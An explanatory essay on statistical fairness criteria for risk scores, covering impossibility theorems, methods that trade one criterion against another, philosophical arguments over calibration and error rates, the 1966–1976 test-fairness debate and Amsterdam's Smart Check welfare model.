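The employer choosing between applicants from Ashton and Burley could do this. When both error rates are 20 percent in each town, 80 percent of the people selected from Ashton would pass the course, compared with 50 percent of those selected from Burley. Among the people rejected, 20 percent of those from Ashton would pass, compared with 6 percent of those from Burley. If each applicant's score is the percentage for their town and for whether they were selected or rejected, Ashton's applicants score 80 or 20 and Burley's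 score 50 or 6. These scores are calibrated, and selecting everyone who scores above 40, whatever their town, produces the same error rates in both towns.

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem still holds. Applicants who would pass have an average score of 68 in Ashton and 41 in Burley, so the score violates balance even though the decisions satisfy equalized odds.

Reich and Vijaykumar prove that such a score exists only if, in every group, the outcome rate is at or above the cutoff among people selected and below it among people rejected. If the employer's cutoff were 60, Burley's score of 50 would be too low. The tool would have to select Burley applicants who would pass at a rate at least six times the rate for those who would fail, compared with four times in the example. Better data about applicants can make that possible, and removing data can prevent it.

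Reich and Vijaykumar applied the method to COMPAS. They converted the scores to probabilities, set the cutoff at 54 percent, and produced new scores that were calibrated for both races and led to equal error rates. But the method gives up predictive parity. It also randomizes some scores, so two defendants with the same record can receive different ones. And it deliberately makes the scores less informative, so a judge or employer who could see the full records would have a reason to depart from the score.

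In their second application, they simulated a lender that approves only applicants with at least about a 90 percent chance of paying their bills. The most accurate scores, built from survey data with more than 1,800 variables, led it to approve 79.5 percent of creditworthy applicants with higher education and 66.1 percent of those without. The adjusted scores brought both figures to 72.7 percent and raised the lender's average loss from 0.517 to 0.532, on a scale where a wrongly refused loan counts as 1 and a bad loan as 10. The false positive rates still differed, at 30 and 34 percent. Deleting sensitive variables instead gave lower approval rates for creditworthy applicants in both groups, 60.3 and 51.8 percent, and a higher loss of 0.591.

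### Looking for the best compromise

In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) look for the smallest change to a tool's scores that brings demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity all within chosen margins. Their method sorts people into bands by score and calculates, for each group, what share of each band to move to another band. Predictive parity makes this calculation hard because it compares fractions whose denominators change as people move. Hsu and colleagues therefore rewrite the problem as an integer program, which lets a solver report how far its best answer could be from the true optimum. On COMPAS, this possible gap still averaged 17 percent with a 10-minute limit on solving time.

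Accuracy here means AUC, the probability that a model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. In one comparison on new data, the adjustment lowered AUC only from 0.832 to 0.831. It cut the largest gap in demographic parity from 2.1 to 1.1 points and the gap in equalized odds from 3.3 to 1.4 points. But the gap in predictive parity went from 14.7 to 15.5 points, a change within the margin of error. In a second comparison, the predictive parity gap fell from 10.9 to 9.9 points.

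Hsu and colleagues conclude that trade-offs between fairness definitions can be negligible in practice, though they accept the theoretical limits. Their results support this for accuracy and two of the criteria, but their method barely changed a large gap in predictive parity. The small gaps they report are also for the worst single band, and gaps in separate bands can add up. With ten bands, a 1-point gap in each can produce a 5-point difference between groups in the share of people above a cutoff.

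### Declining to decide

A tool can also leave some cases to a person. Suppose the employer's tool sorts applicants into "likely", "unclear" and "unlikely" to pass. It selects the likely applicants, rejects the unlikely ones and sends the unclear ones to an interview. In Ashton it labels 300 applicants likely, of whom 240 would pass, and 300 unlikely, of whom 30 would. In Burley it labels 100 likely, of whom 80 would pass, and 100 unlikely, of whom 10 would. Among the applicants the tool selects or rejects, the PPV is 80 percent, the false positive rate is 18 percent and the false negative rate is 11 percent in both towns. The tool also satisfies demographic parity among these applicants, because it selects half of them in each town.

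This works because the people the tool decides on were selected so that 45 percent would pass in each town. The interviewer decides on the rest, 400 people from Ashton and 800 from Burley. Of these, 57.5 percent would pass in Ashton and about 14 percent in Burley. An interviewer who makes any mistakes is therefore subject to the same theorem, with a wider gap in base rates than the original 50 and 20 percent.

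Deferring some cases can't remove the conflict when two groups have different base rates. A group's base rate is a weighted average of the rates among its decided and deferred cases. If the decided cases have equal base rates across the groups, either the deferred cases have different ones or the tool defers a larger share of one group. Whether deferral is a burden depends on what waiting involves. A deferred applicant may get an interview as a second chance, but a deferred defendant may wait in jail.

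### Why a longer list of criteria is never complete

Each of these methods meets its target criteria but leaves a gap in some other measure, so an obvious response is to add that measure to the criteria. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that this process never ends. In their framework, a criterion assigns each person a number calculated from their record, and it holds if the average number is the same in both groups. For demographic parity, the number is 1 for people the tool flags and 0 for everyone else. Equalized odds compares the same averages among people with the same outcome.

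The proof is geometric. Each group's data is like a point in a room, with an arrow from one point to the other. Each criterion measures how far the arrow extends in one direction, and it holds if that distance is zero. If the only criteria are north–south and east–west, an arrow pointing straight up satisfies both. The mathematical space that represents the data has infinitely many independent directions instead of three, so any finite list of criteria leaves some unchecked. The groups necessarily violate the criterion that measures along the arrow itself.

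For example, suppose half the defendants in one group have no prior arrests and the other half have four, while everyone in the second group has two. The average is two in both groups, so a criterion that compares averages is met, but one that compares the share of defendants with at least three prior arrests is not.

The theorem states that if the groups' data differ at all, and every criterion on a finite list holds, another criterion fails. It applies even when base rates are equal. In the earlier impossibility theorems, the listed criteria conflict with one another, but here they can all hold without establishing that the groups' data are the same. An infinite list can rule out remaining differences. For example, requiring equal selection rates at every possible cutoff forces the two groups' scores to have the same distribution. But when base rates differ, requiring such a complete list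 for any two of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration leads to the same conflict as in the earlier theorems.

#### How quickly the remaining difference shrinks

A longer list still helps. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the best list of $m$ criteria checks the $m$ directions in which people's data vary most. The largest difference that can remain is then

$$R\,\lambda_{m+1}^{\,r}$$

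where $\lambda_{m+1}$ is the amount of variation in the next direction, and $R$ and $r$ limit how much of the difference between groups can lie in directions with little variation. If the variation falls off like $m^{-\alpha}$, the remainder shrinks like $m^{-\alpha r}$. They prove that $r=1/2$ is valid for every pair of groups, so with $\alpha=2$, doubling the list halves the worst case.

Results on real data were often better than the worst case. On COMPAS, two criteria left 10 percent of the squared distance between Black and white defendants, or about a third of the distance itself. It took 12 criteria to reach the same level for men and women in a census income dataset, and 30 for white and non-white Californians in another.

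The corresponding guarantee for calibrated scores is much weaker. If a calibrated score satisfies the best $m$ criteria for equal error rates, its average error is at most $1/(\sqrt{m+1}\,|p_a-p_b|)$. A calibrated score's average error never exceeds 0.5 anyway, so with the 13-point difference between $p_a$ and $p_b$ in the paper's COMPAS data, the bound is uninformative until $m$ reaches about 230.

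#### The price of predictive signal

The same paper calculates how much unfairness a useful tool must accept. For yes-or-no decisions, the result is

$$|p_a-p_b|\cdot|\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}| \;\le\; \varepsilon+\rho$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the gap in selection rates between the groups, and $\rho$ is the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. The *predictive signal*, $\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$, is how much more often the tool flags people with the outcome than people without it, and can be taken from either group. For a given signal, the minimum unfairness grows in proportion to the difference in base rates. When the groups have equal error rates, $\rho$ is zero and the inequality becomes the equation for the selection-rate gap that made demographic parity fail in the Ashton and Burley example.

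On ProPublica's counts, COMPAS's signal was 0.27 for Black defendants and 0.29 for white defendants, and the two groups' base rates differed by 12 points. The gaps between the groups in selection rates and false positive rates therefore had to add up to at least 3.5 points. They added up to 45 points, 24 in selection rates and 21 in false positive rates. A tool with equal error rates and a similar signal could have come close to the minimum, but it would still have violated predictive parity, which this sum leaves out.

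The limit also applies to cleaning the data first by replacing people's records with features that reveal nothing about their group. If the base rates differ and the features have the same distribution in both groups, overall and among people with the same outcome, then the features contain no information about the outcome.

### Does every difference between groups matter?

The theorem about finite lists treats any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness. Men and women differ in average shoe size, so one of the infinitely many criteria a lender could fail is a requirement that shoe sizes be equal, though nobody would blame the lender for failing it. Some differences should even affect decisions. For example, a doctor should take into account that a disease is more common in women. Matsui Smola and Smola accept in an appendix that whether a difference matters for a decision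 depends on the application. But they claim in their abstract that no finite checklist ever certifies "fairness itself", which follows only if fairness requires the groups' data to be identical.

For yes-or-no labels, a short list of criteria can cover every rate in a table of labels against outcomes. The table has four cells per group, and the base rate, false positive rate and false negative rate together determine their proportions. If those three rates are the same in both groups, so is every other rate calculated from the table. The dispute over COMPAS's labels was about rates of this kind, and the conflict arose without any criterion outside the list.

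The theorem matters more for criteria that compare subgroups within each group. A lender could approve half of all men and half of all women, with equal error rates, while rejecting nearly every woman under 30 and approving nearly every older one. Many people would call that unfair to young women, and an audit that compared only men with women would miss it. Adding age would catch this case but miss others, such as differences by district or type of job. An auditor can't check every combination, so they have to decide which ones could hide serious unfairness.

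Matsui Smola and Smola also write that unfairness originates in the data, not in the algorithm. But they assume an algorithm that does not use group membership, which excludes the most obvious kind of discrimination. Their own inequality also shows how much the algorithm can matter, since the Broward data allowed a total gap close to 3.5 points and COMPAS's was 45. Identical data would not guarantee fair treatment either. If two groups had the same records and outcomes, a lender who refused everyone born in March would treat the groups alike and satisfy every criterion on the infinite list, but the people born in March would still have reason to complain.

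## What reasons are there to prefer one fairness criterion to another?

When base rates differ, a useful tool has to violate some fairness criterion, and the theorems don't determine which one. Berk and colleagues concluded that complete neutrality between races or sexes is unachievable, which suggests that every prediction is unfair to somebody. But some of the criteria may misdescribe fairness. A tool could then violate those criteria without treating anyone unfairly, and the theorems would show only that fairness conflicts with something else.

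### A fair predictor that violates ten criteria

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that fairness does not require most of the criteria researchers have proposed. He lists eleven, three for scores and eight for yes-or-no predictions, and tests each by checking whether an obviously fair predictor can violate it. He uses coins as his example instead of COMPAS because people disagree too much about whether real predictions are fair.

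Everyone in a population receives a coin at random and then goes, also at random, to room A or room B. Each coin has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. A predictor uses that number as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do better.

Suppose room A contains 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125, and room B contains 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land exactly in proportion to their chances, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The predictor nevertheless produces these results:

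| Quantity | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of "heads" predictions that are right (PPV) | 75% | 60% |
| Share of "tails" predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
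| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Each row is a quantity that one of the eleven criteria requires to be equal in both rooms, and all ten quantities differ. The remaining criterion, calibration within groups, is met because a coin labeled 0.6 has the same chance of landing heads in either room. The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have labels closer to 0.5, which makes their flips harder to predict. Giving everybody a score of 0.5 would meet all of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions, but it would ignore the labels.

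If the coin predictor is fair, then fairness does not require any of the ten criteria. Hedden argues that even if people won or lost money depending on the predictions about them, nobody would be treated differently because of their room. This is his reply to the objection that the question of fairness doesn't arise because nothing happens to the people in the rooms. He accepts that violating one of the ten can be *evidence* of unfairness, for example if the cause turns out to be a tool's use of race. He defends calibration with the familiar argument that a score should mean the same thing whatever a person's group.

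### People and coins

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but it doesn't show that equal error rates never matter. Hedden acknowledges that rooms are unlike races, since no one has been oppressed because of their room and a person's room doesn't affect their coin. He also expects that real groups with equal base rates would usually have more similar spreads of risk than his two rooms do.

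Viganò and colleagues put more weight on the difference between coins and people in *People Are Not Coins* (2022), a reply to Hedden that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute has summarized. The label on a coin describes that coin, while a risk score is based on how other people with similar records have behaved. A defendant, unlike the owner of a labeled coin, can therefore dispute the choice of people he is compared with. Fairness might then require a criterion for predictions about people that it does not require for coins. Hedden tries to extend his argument by imagining a perfectly calibrated prediction of loan defaults and sorting the borrowers into rooms at random. Error rates might differ between the rooms without any unfairness. But random sorting also removes any connection between a person's group and how the lender obtained the data, and critics of COMPAS worry about that connection.

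The difference between coins and people also weakens the case for calibration. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), the philosopher Lily Hu challenges the common claim that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them but not for others. In her example, among people to whom a tool gives a score of 8, the outcome occurs for 80 percent of white people, Black people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, but for 92.5 percent of men and 67.5 percent of women. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8, has an 80 percent chance of the outcome as a white person, 67.5 percent as a woman, and 70 percent as a 20-year-old white woman. Statisticians call the question of which figure to use the *reference class problem*.

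Only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group, because one such group is the people whose outcomes the tool predicted wrongly. COMPAS, for example, is roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) report in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that about 55 percent of women with a score of 7 reoffend, compared with about 65 percent of men with the same score. Women with a 7 reoffend about as often as men with a 5.

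Hu adds that knowing the right reference class for every person would make calibration unnecessary, since a judge could look up each person's probability directly. In the coin example, the label already gives that probability. Her argument is strongest against treating calibration as a guarantee to individuals. A court would still have reason to reject a tool whose scores meant different things for Black and white defendants, but calibration would not establish what a particular defendant's score means.

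Calibration can also conflict with the popular idea that a tool should not use a person's group to make predictions. Hedden considers a version of his coin example in which the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of landing heads and each coin in room B has a 0.3 chance. Predictions can be calibrated in both rooms only if they take the room into account. In such cases, Hedden is inclined to give up the requirement that predictions ignore group membership.

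### Whom a miscalibrated score hurts

Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that fairness only sometimes requires calibration. They use the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's account of discrimination, which covers acts that treat people worse because they belong to a socially important group. Such an act is discriminatory if acts of its kind leave the group worse off than others, or if the motive is animosity or a belief that the group is inferior. Applying this account to a score requires working out who gains and who loses when people use the score.

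In their first example, Ann and Bob use a film recommender that gives each of them a probability of enjoying a film. A film they enjoy is worth $+1$, one they dislike is worth $-1$, and staying home is worth 0. The expected value of a film with probability $p$ is $2p-1$, so they should watch it when $p$ is above 0.5. If all probabilities are equally common, this rule earns an average of

$$\int_{0.5}^{1}(2p-1)\,dp = \frac{1}{4}$$

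per recommendation. Ann, whose scores are calibrated, gets this average. Suppose Bob's scores are 20 points too high. He then watches every film with a true probability above 0.3, and his average drops to 0.21. If the recommender is calibrated for women but not for men, it leaves men worse off because they are men.

Equal error rates would not protect Bob. Suppose men and women watch the same number of films they should have skipped, but each of the men's films had a 10 percent chance of pleasing them and each of the women's had a 40 percent chance. The men lose 0.8 per film on average, and the women lose 0.2.

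The other example is a judge deciding on parole. Loi and Heitz assume that the only harm is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended, and they count each such case as one unit of harm. The judge uses different cutoffs for men and women to equalize their error rates. The high-risk label is then not calibrated, because it corresponds to different rates of reoffending for men and women. But men and women who would not reoffend face the same expected harm, so neither group is worse off.

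The conclusion about the judge depends on counting harm only among people who would not reoffend. Loi and Heitz concede in a footnote that averaging over everyone can give a different answer. If the false positive rate in Broward County were 23.5 percent for both races, 14 percent of all white defendants and 11 percent of all Black defendants would be wrongly flagged, because a larger share of white defendants did not reoffend. Equalized odds is the right criterion for the judge only if people who would not reoffend have a special claim to protection from this harm. That claim is plausible, but it is a judgment about what people deserve.

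Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that when hiring is done without algorithms, people do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. Another option is to keep only part of calibration. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a criterion called Spanning, which every calibrated score meets and which is compatible with equalized odds in nontrivial cases. Spanning would still need a moral defense, since a judge might care about the part of calibration it gives up.

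### Hellman's defense of error rates

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends comparing error rates. According to Raghavan's survey of responses to the theorems, she argues that calibration concerns beliefs, while fairness concerns actions. Whether to jail a defendant believed to have a 40 percent chance of reoffending also depends on how bad it is to jail someone who would have done nothing wrong, compared with releasing someone who commits a crime.

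Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which she takes to reflect how a decision-maker weighs the two mistakes. In Broward County, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and about half the false negative rate for white defendants. This makes it look as if the county minded jailing an innocent white person more than an innocent Black person.

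But the coin example shows that the ratio can differ between groups even when the predictor weighs mistakes the same way for both. Its cutoff of 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad in both rooms, yet the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. ProPublica's analysis also used one cutoff for both races, and since COMPAS is roughly calibrated by race, that cutoff corresponds to about the same risk of rearrest for both. The ratios could differ widely just because the two groups' scores are distributed differently. Hedden notes that Hellman treats an unequal ratio as possible evidence of unfairness and does not claim that fairness requires equal ratios.

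The coin example does not rebut Hardt and colleagues' argument that equalized odds gives a lender a reason to find better data. Raghavan quotes one of them, Nathan Srebro, as saying that under unequal error rates the disadvantaged group is "paying the price for the uncertainty". Nobody could reduce the uncertainty in room B, because the label already gives everything there is to know about a coin, but a court can often find out more about a defendant. Unequal error rates are more objectionable when better information is available and nobody has collected it.

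### When meeting a criterion makes people worse off

Corbett-Davies and colleagues object to choosing between criteria. They think a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, work out the costs and benefits of each action, and treat people with the same risk alike. Their main example is diabetes screening. If a test costs $c$, counting inconvenience as well as money, and early treatment is worth $b$ to a person who has the disease, then a person with risk $r$ should take the test when $rb$ exceeds $c$, so the cutoff is $c/b$. If treatment is worth 50 times the cost of the test, the cutoff is 2 percent.

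One study estimated diabetes risk from the age, weight and race of about 15,000 American adults and applied a recommended screening cutoff of 1.5 percent. About 11 percent of Asian Americans and 9 percent of white Americans in the data have diabetes. The cutoff would send 81 percent of Asian Americans and 69 percent of white Americans for a test, which violates demographic parity. It also violates equalized odds, because it would test 79 percent of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67 percent of white Americans without it.

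Raising the cutoff for Asian Americans to 2.2 percent and lowering it for white Americans to 1 percent would mean testing 75 percent of each group. Some Asian Americans would then miss a test worth having, and some white Americans would take one that wasn't, with no benefit to anyone. This general problem is called *inframarginality*. A cutoff is fair or unfair because of how it treats people near it, but error rates also depend on how many people are far above or below it.

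A cutoff of 1.5 percent implies that treatment is worth about 67 times the cost of the test. In the worst cases, an Asian American with a 2.2 percent risk who goes untested loses, on average, a little under half the cost of one test, and a white American with a 1 percent risk who takes the test loses about a third of that cost. The example shows that demographic parity can harm both groups, but the harm here is small, and someone who valued equal screening rates for other reasons might accept it.

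Leaving race out of the estimate would do more damage. Asian Americans have more diabetes than white Americans of the same age and weight, so a score that ignored race would underestimate their risk. A 1.5 percent cutoff would then work like a 3 percent cutoff for Asian Americans and a 1 percent cutoff for white Americans.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that, for almost every set of risk distributions, no policy that maximizes benefit satisfies demographic parity or equal false positive rates. "Almost every" means that the chance of finding an exception among distributions drawn at random is zero, much as two people's heights never match to every decimal place. The theorem is about exact equality, and how much benefit is lost by satisfying a criterion in a real case depends on how different the distributions are.

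#### Choosing students

Diabetes screening is an easy case because there are enough tests for everyone and each patient wants much the same thing. College admissions are harder because places are limited and people disagree about how to weigh academic success against diversity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues model a college that sees each applicant's race and test score. In the model, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both preparation for college and test scores. They consider everyone who wants more graduates and more diversity, however they weigh the two.

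In this model, several popular criteria lead to policies that are *strongly Pareto dominated*, meaning everyone in this range would prefer some other available policy. One such criterion is counterfactual equalized odds, which requires the college to admit the same share of each race among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who would not. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), which introduced the model, found that some of the policies meeting these criteria produce fewer graduates and less diversity than a policy that aims only at graduation.

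The result is most extreme for *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that an applicant's chance of admission would be the same if they had belonged to another race, even if their test score would also have been different. The applicants with the highest chance of admission must have a chance equal to the average for the people they might have been in the other group. If applicants might have had any test score in the other group, that average covers everyone in it. Nobody there has a higher chance, so everyone there must have that same chance. Every other applicant in the first group must also match this average, so the college has to admit students by a lottery in which everyone has the same chance.

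Suppose 1,000 people apply for 200 places. Sixty of the 200 minority applicants and 320 of the other 800 have strong scores. Strong applicants graduate 90 percent of the time and the rest 40 percent. A lottery would admit about 40 minority students and produce about 118 graduates. Admitting the 60 strong minority applicants and 140 of the other strong applicants would produce 180 graduates. The second policy produces more graduates and admits more students from the group that the criterion was supposed to protect.

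At least one criterion does better. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) uses the same admissions model to test a "no-worse-off" criterion, which compares each group's graduation rate under the college's policy with what it would have been if the college did not exist. Many of the best policies meet it. The criterion requires that no group lose compared with a baseline, not that groups be equal, which makes it closer to a definition of harm than the other criteria are.

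Calling a policy dominated assumes that the list of goals is complete. Someone who believes that equally qualified applicants of different races are owed equal chances would say that the model leaves this goal out, and that achieving it is worth having fewer graduates. It is harder to defend the lottery this way, because it gives unqualified applicants the same chance as qualified ones.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* does not recommend calibration as a substitute. An earlier version, by Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), describes how a bank could discriminate with a calibrated score. Suppose that 30 percent of applicants in one neighborhood default, and the bank refuses anyone with a risk above 20 percent. Half the applicants there have steady incomes and default only 10 percent of the time, but the bank ignores income and scores everyone there at 30 percent. As long as applicants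 of different races default at the same rate within each neighborhood, the score is calibrated by race. But if most minority applicants live in that neighborhood, the bank can refuse most of the creditworthy ones this way, and checking calibration would not reveal that it ignored their incomes.

### What the data record

Treating people with the same estimated risk alike is fair only if the estimates are right. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian argue in *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2016) that the choice of criterion depends on an assumption about whether such measurements are accurate. They distinguish the qualities that ought to determine a decision, such as ability, from the records used to measure them, such as test scores. Someone who thinks the records are accurate (a view they call "what you see is what you get") has reason to treat people with similar records similarly.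 Someone who thinks that the groups are alike in these qualities, and that differences in the records come from how people made them (a view they call "we're all equal"), has reason to want equal results for the groups. The records alone can't settle which view is right, because the two views disagree about whether the records are accurate.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in each of two districts, 400 of 1,000 people released from jail commit another crime. A tool flags 320 of those 400 and 120 of the other 600, so it treats the districts identically. But police in the eastern district catch half of the people who reoffend, and police in the western district catch three-quarters, whether or not the tool flagged them. An auditor who relies on arrests would see this:

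| | East, from arrests | West, from arrests | Both districts, from actual crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 35% | 29% | 20% |
| PPV | 36% | 55% | 73% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share flagged | 44% | 44% | 44% |

The auditor would conclude that the tool violates both predictive parity and equalized odds, though it meets both when judged by actual crimes. Demographic parity gives the right answer because it ignores outcomes, but for the same reason it would give the wrong answer if people in the west actually reoffended more often. The measured false negative rate is also accurate, but only because the police were equally likely to catch flagged and unflagged people.

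Raghavan describes work by Blum and Stangl showing that equalizing error rates in biased data can make predictions more accurate, under certain assumptions about how the bias arose. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a common remedy for biased arrest records is to predict only arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less distorted. That helps with crime, but a college or an employer may have no equally reliable outcome to predict.

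### Changing the decision

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms and public policy, thinks the argument over criteria has the wrong starting point. According to Raghavan, Green finds it too narrow to look only at individual decisions, and proposes a "substantive" fairness that starts with existing injustices and tries to remedy them. A government could reduce the inequalities that make base rates differ, or change what happens to the people a tool flags.

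Chouldechova's sentencing rule shows how much changing the consequence of a higher-risk label could matter. If the label added one month of supervision instead of 12 months in prison, the gap in average added time between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend would shrink from 2.6 months to about 6 days. COMPAS would still violate equalized odds, but the violation would matter much less.

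Sandra Mayson, a legal scholar Raghavan also discusses, goes further and suggests treating high risk as a sign that a person needs support. This would reverse ProPublica's complaint. If a higher-risk label brought help with housing or work, the people wronged would be those who needed help and didn't get it, and COMPAS missed a much larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones. Bernard Harcourt, also a legal scholar, rejects prediction in criminal justice entirely because he thinks punishment should depend on what people have done.

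Hedden agrees that the best remedy is often outside the predictor, though he thinks the predictor itself can be fair. He compares the predictor to a city's rush-hour driving fee, which weighs more heavily on poor drivers. A government could keep the fee simple and cut poor people's taxes. But he acknowledges that a company selling a risk score cannot cut taxes or change bail rules, and a local government may be unable to pass the necessary laws. Raghavan adds that private companies may lack both the expertise and the incentive to address inequality. Someone designing a tool next month may therefore still have to choose a criterion, even if Green is right about what would be best.

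### Which comparison matters

Raghavan finds no consensus on which criterion to prefer. Some of the disagreement is about facts. If Broward County's arrest records greatly exaggerated the difference in reoffending between Black and white defendants, Northpointe's defense would be much weaker. If the records were accurate and no better information about defendants were available, ProPublica's charge of bias would be harder to sustain.

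Even with those facts settled, people could disagree about which comparison matters most. ProPublica and Northpointe compared one group with another, while Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared what happens to each person under one policy with what would have happened to the same person under another.

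## What happened when institutions had to choose a criterion?

American schools and employers faced this choice about fifty years before ProPublica and Northpointe argued over COMPAS. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers and by universities that took federal money, and people soon asked whether the tests these institutions used to pick applicants broke the law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed, which produced several of today's fairness criteria and a proof that some of them conflict.

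### The testing debate, 1966 to 1976

T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the first formal definition of test bias in 1966. Her method fits one straight line to all students' data to predict college grades from test scores. By her definition, the test is biased for a group if the line's predictions are consistently too high or too low for that group. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little sign of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

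Other researchers objected that a test can meet Cleary's definition and still produce different error rates when base rates differ. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same for every group. The employer's original screening tool passes this check, because it selected 500 applicants from Ashton, where 500 would pass the course, and 200 from Burley, where 200 would. If the tool were changed to give Burley the same error rates as Ashton, it would select 320 Burley applicants, a ratio of 1.6, and fail the check.

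Richard Darlington showed in the same year that these definitions conflict. He rewrote each one as a rule about how strongly a person's group, $A$, may correlate with their test score, $R$, given how each correlates with later performance, $Y$. This assumes that the three variables follow a joint bell curve. The last column below uses a correlation of 0.2 between group and performance, and 0.5 between test and performance.

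| Definition | Required correlation between group and score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | $\rho_{AY}/\rho_{RY}$ | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | $\rho_{AY}$ | 0.2 |
| Group is related to score only through performance | $\rho_{AY}\times\rho_{RY}$ | 0.1 |
| Group and score are unrelated | 0 | 0 |

The first three rules agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or if group and performance are unrelated. Kleinberg and colleagues found essentially the same two exceptions in 2016. In Darlington's version, a less accurate test can have a stronger correlation with group and still satisfy Cleary's rule, while the third rule becomes stricter as the test gets worse. Thorndike's rule always lies between these two, but Darlington did not recommend it on those grounds, warning that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

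In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates as a fairness criterion, which Hardt and colleagues later named equal opportunity, and Robert Linn described predictive parity without endorsing it. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick defined equalized odds. Their article opened a special issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement*, after which research on mathematical definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped.

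Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this partly to the researchers' own conclusions. Petersen and Novick decided that criteria based on group parity could permit the discrimination they were supposed to correct. They preferred to maximize expected benefit, with an explicit value placed on reducing disadvantage. Darlington had already suggested something similar, a number $k$ for how much predictive accuracy an institution would give up for a more diverse intake. Under both proposals, somebody has to choose the value, and statistics can't determine it. In 2001, Cole and Michael Zieky wrote that three decades of research had not produced any analysis that could "unequivocally indicate fairness or unfairness", and that the profession and the public often disagreed about what fairness was.

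Test makers did keep one method from the period, *differential item functioning*, which checks whether people of the same ability from different groups are equally likely to answer a given question correctly. If they aren't, the designers look for the reason and may drop the question. Designers usually measure ability by the score on the test itself. This makes the method easy to use, but it can only find questions that are out of line with the rest of the test, and would miss a test whose questions all disadvantaged a group equally.

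Researchers had argued in public for ten years without settling on a fairness criterion, but the government picked one for hiring. In 1981 the United States Employment Service began converting each job seeker's test score into a percentile rank within their own ethnic group, a practice called *race-norming*. An employer who hired everyone above the 80th percentile would then hire about a fifth of each group, which is demographic parity. The service adopted race-norming without public debate, but it was highly controversial by the mid-1980s, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

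### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had much better reasons to be careful. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam's welfare department began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019, and gave outside reporters unusual access to it. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* published their findings in 2025. The main article is available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

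Smart Check scored each new welfare application using 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found nothing wrong, so false positives were common, and they were unpleasant for the applicants.

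#### The criterion

Amsterdam chose to equalize the *false positive share*, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in the group. It is easily confused with the false positive rate, which divides by only those who did nothing wrong. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original model on four measures.

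| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share (the city's criterion) | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by three of the measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the second. The second measure is equivalent to predictive parity, but it compares the share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged instead of the share who were rightly flagged. The city rejected it as too concerned with the model's efficiency, and preferred to spread needless investigations evenly across the groups.

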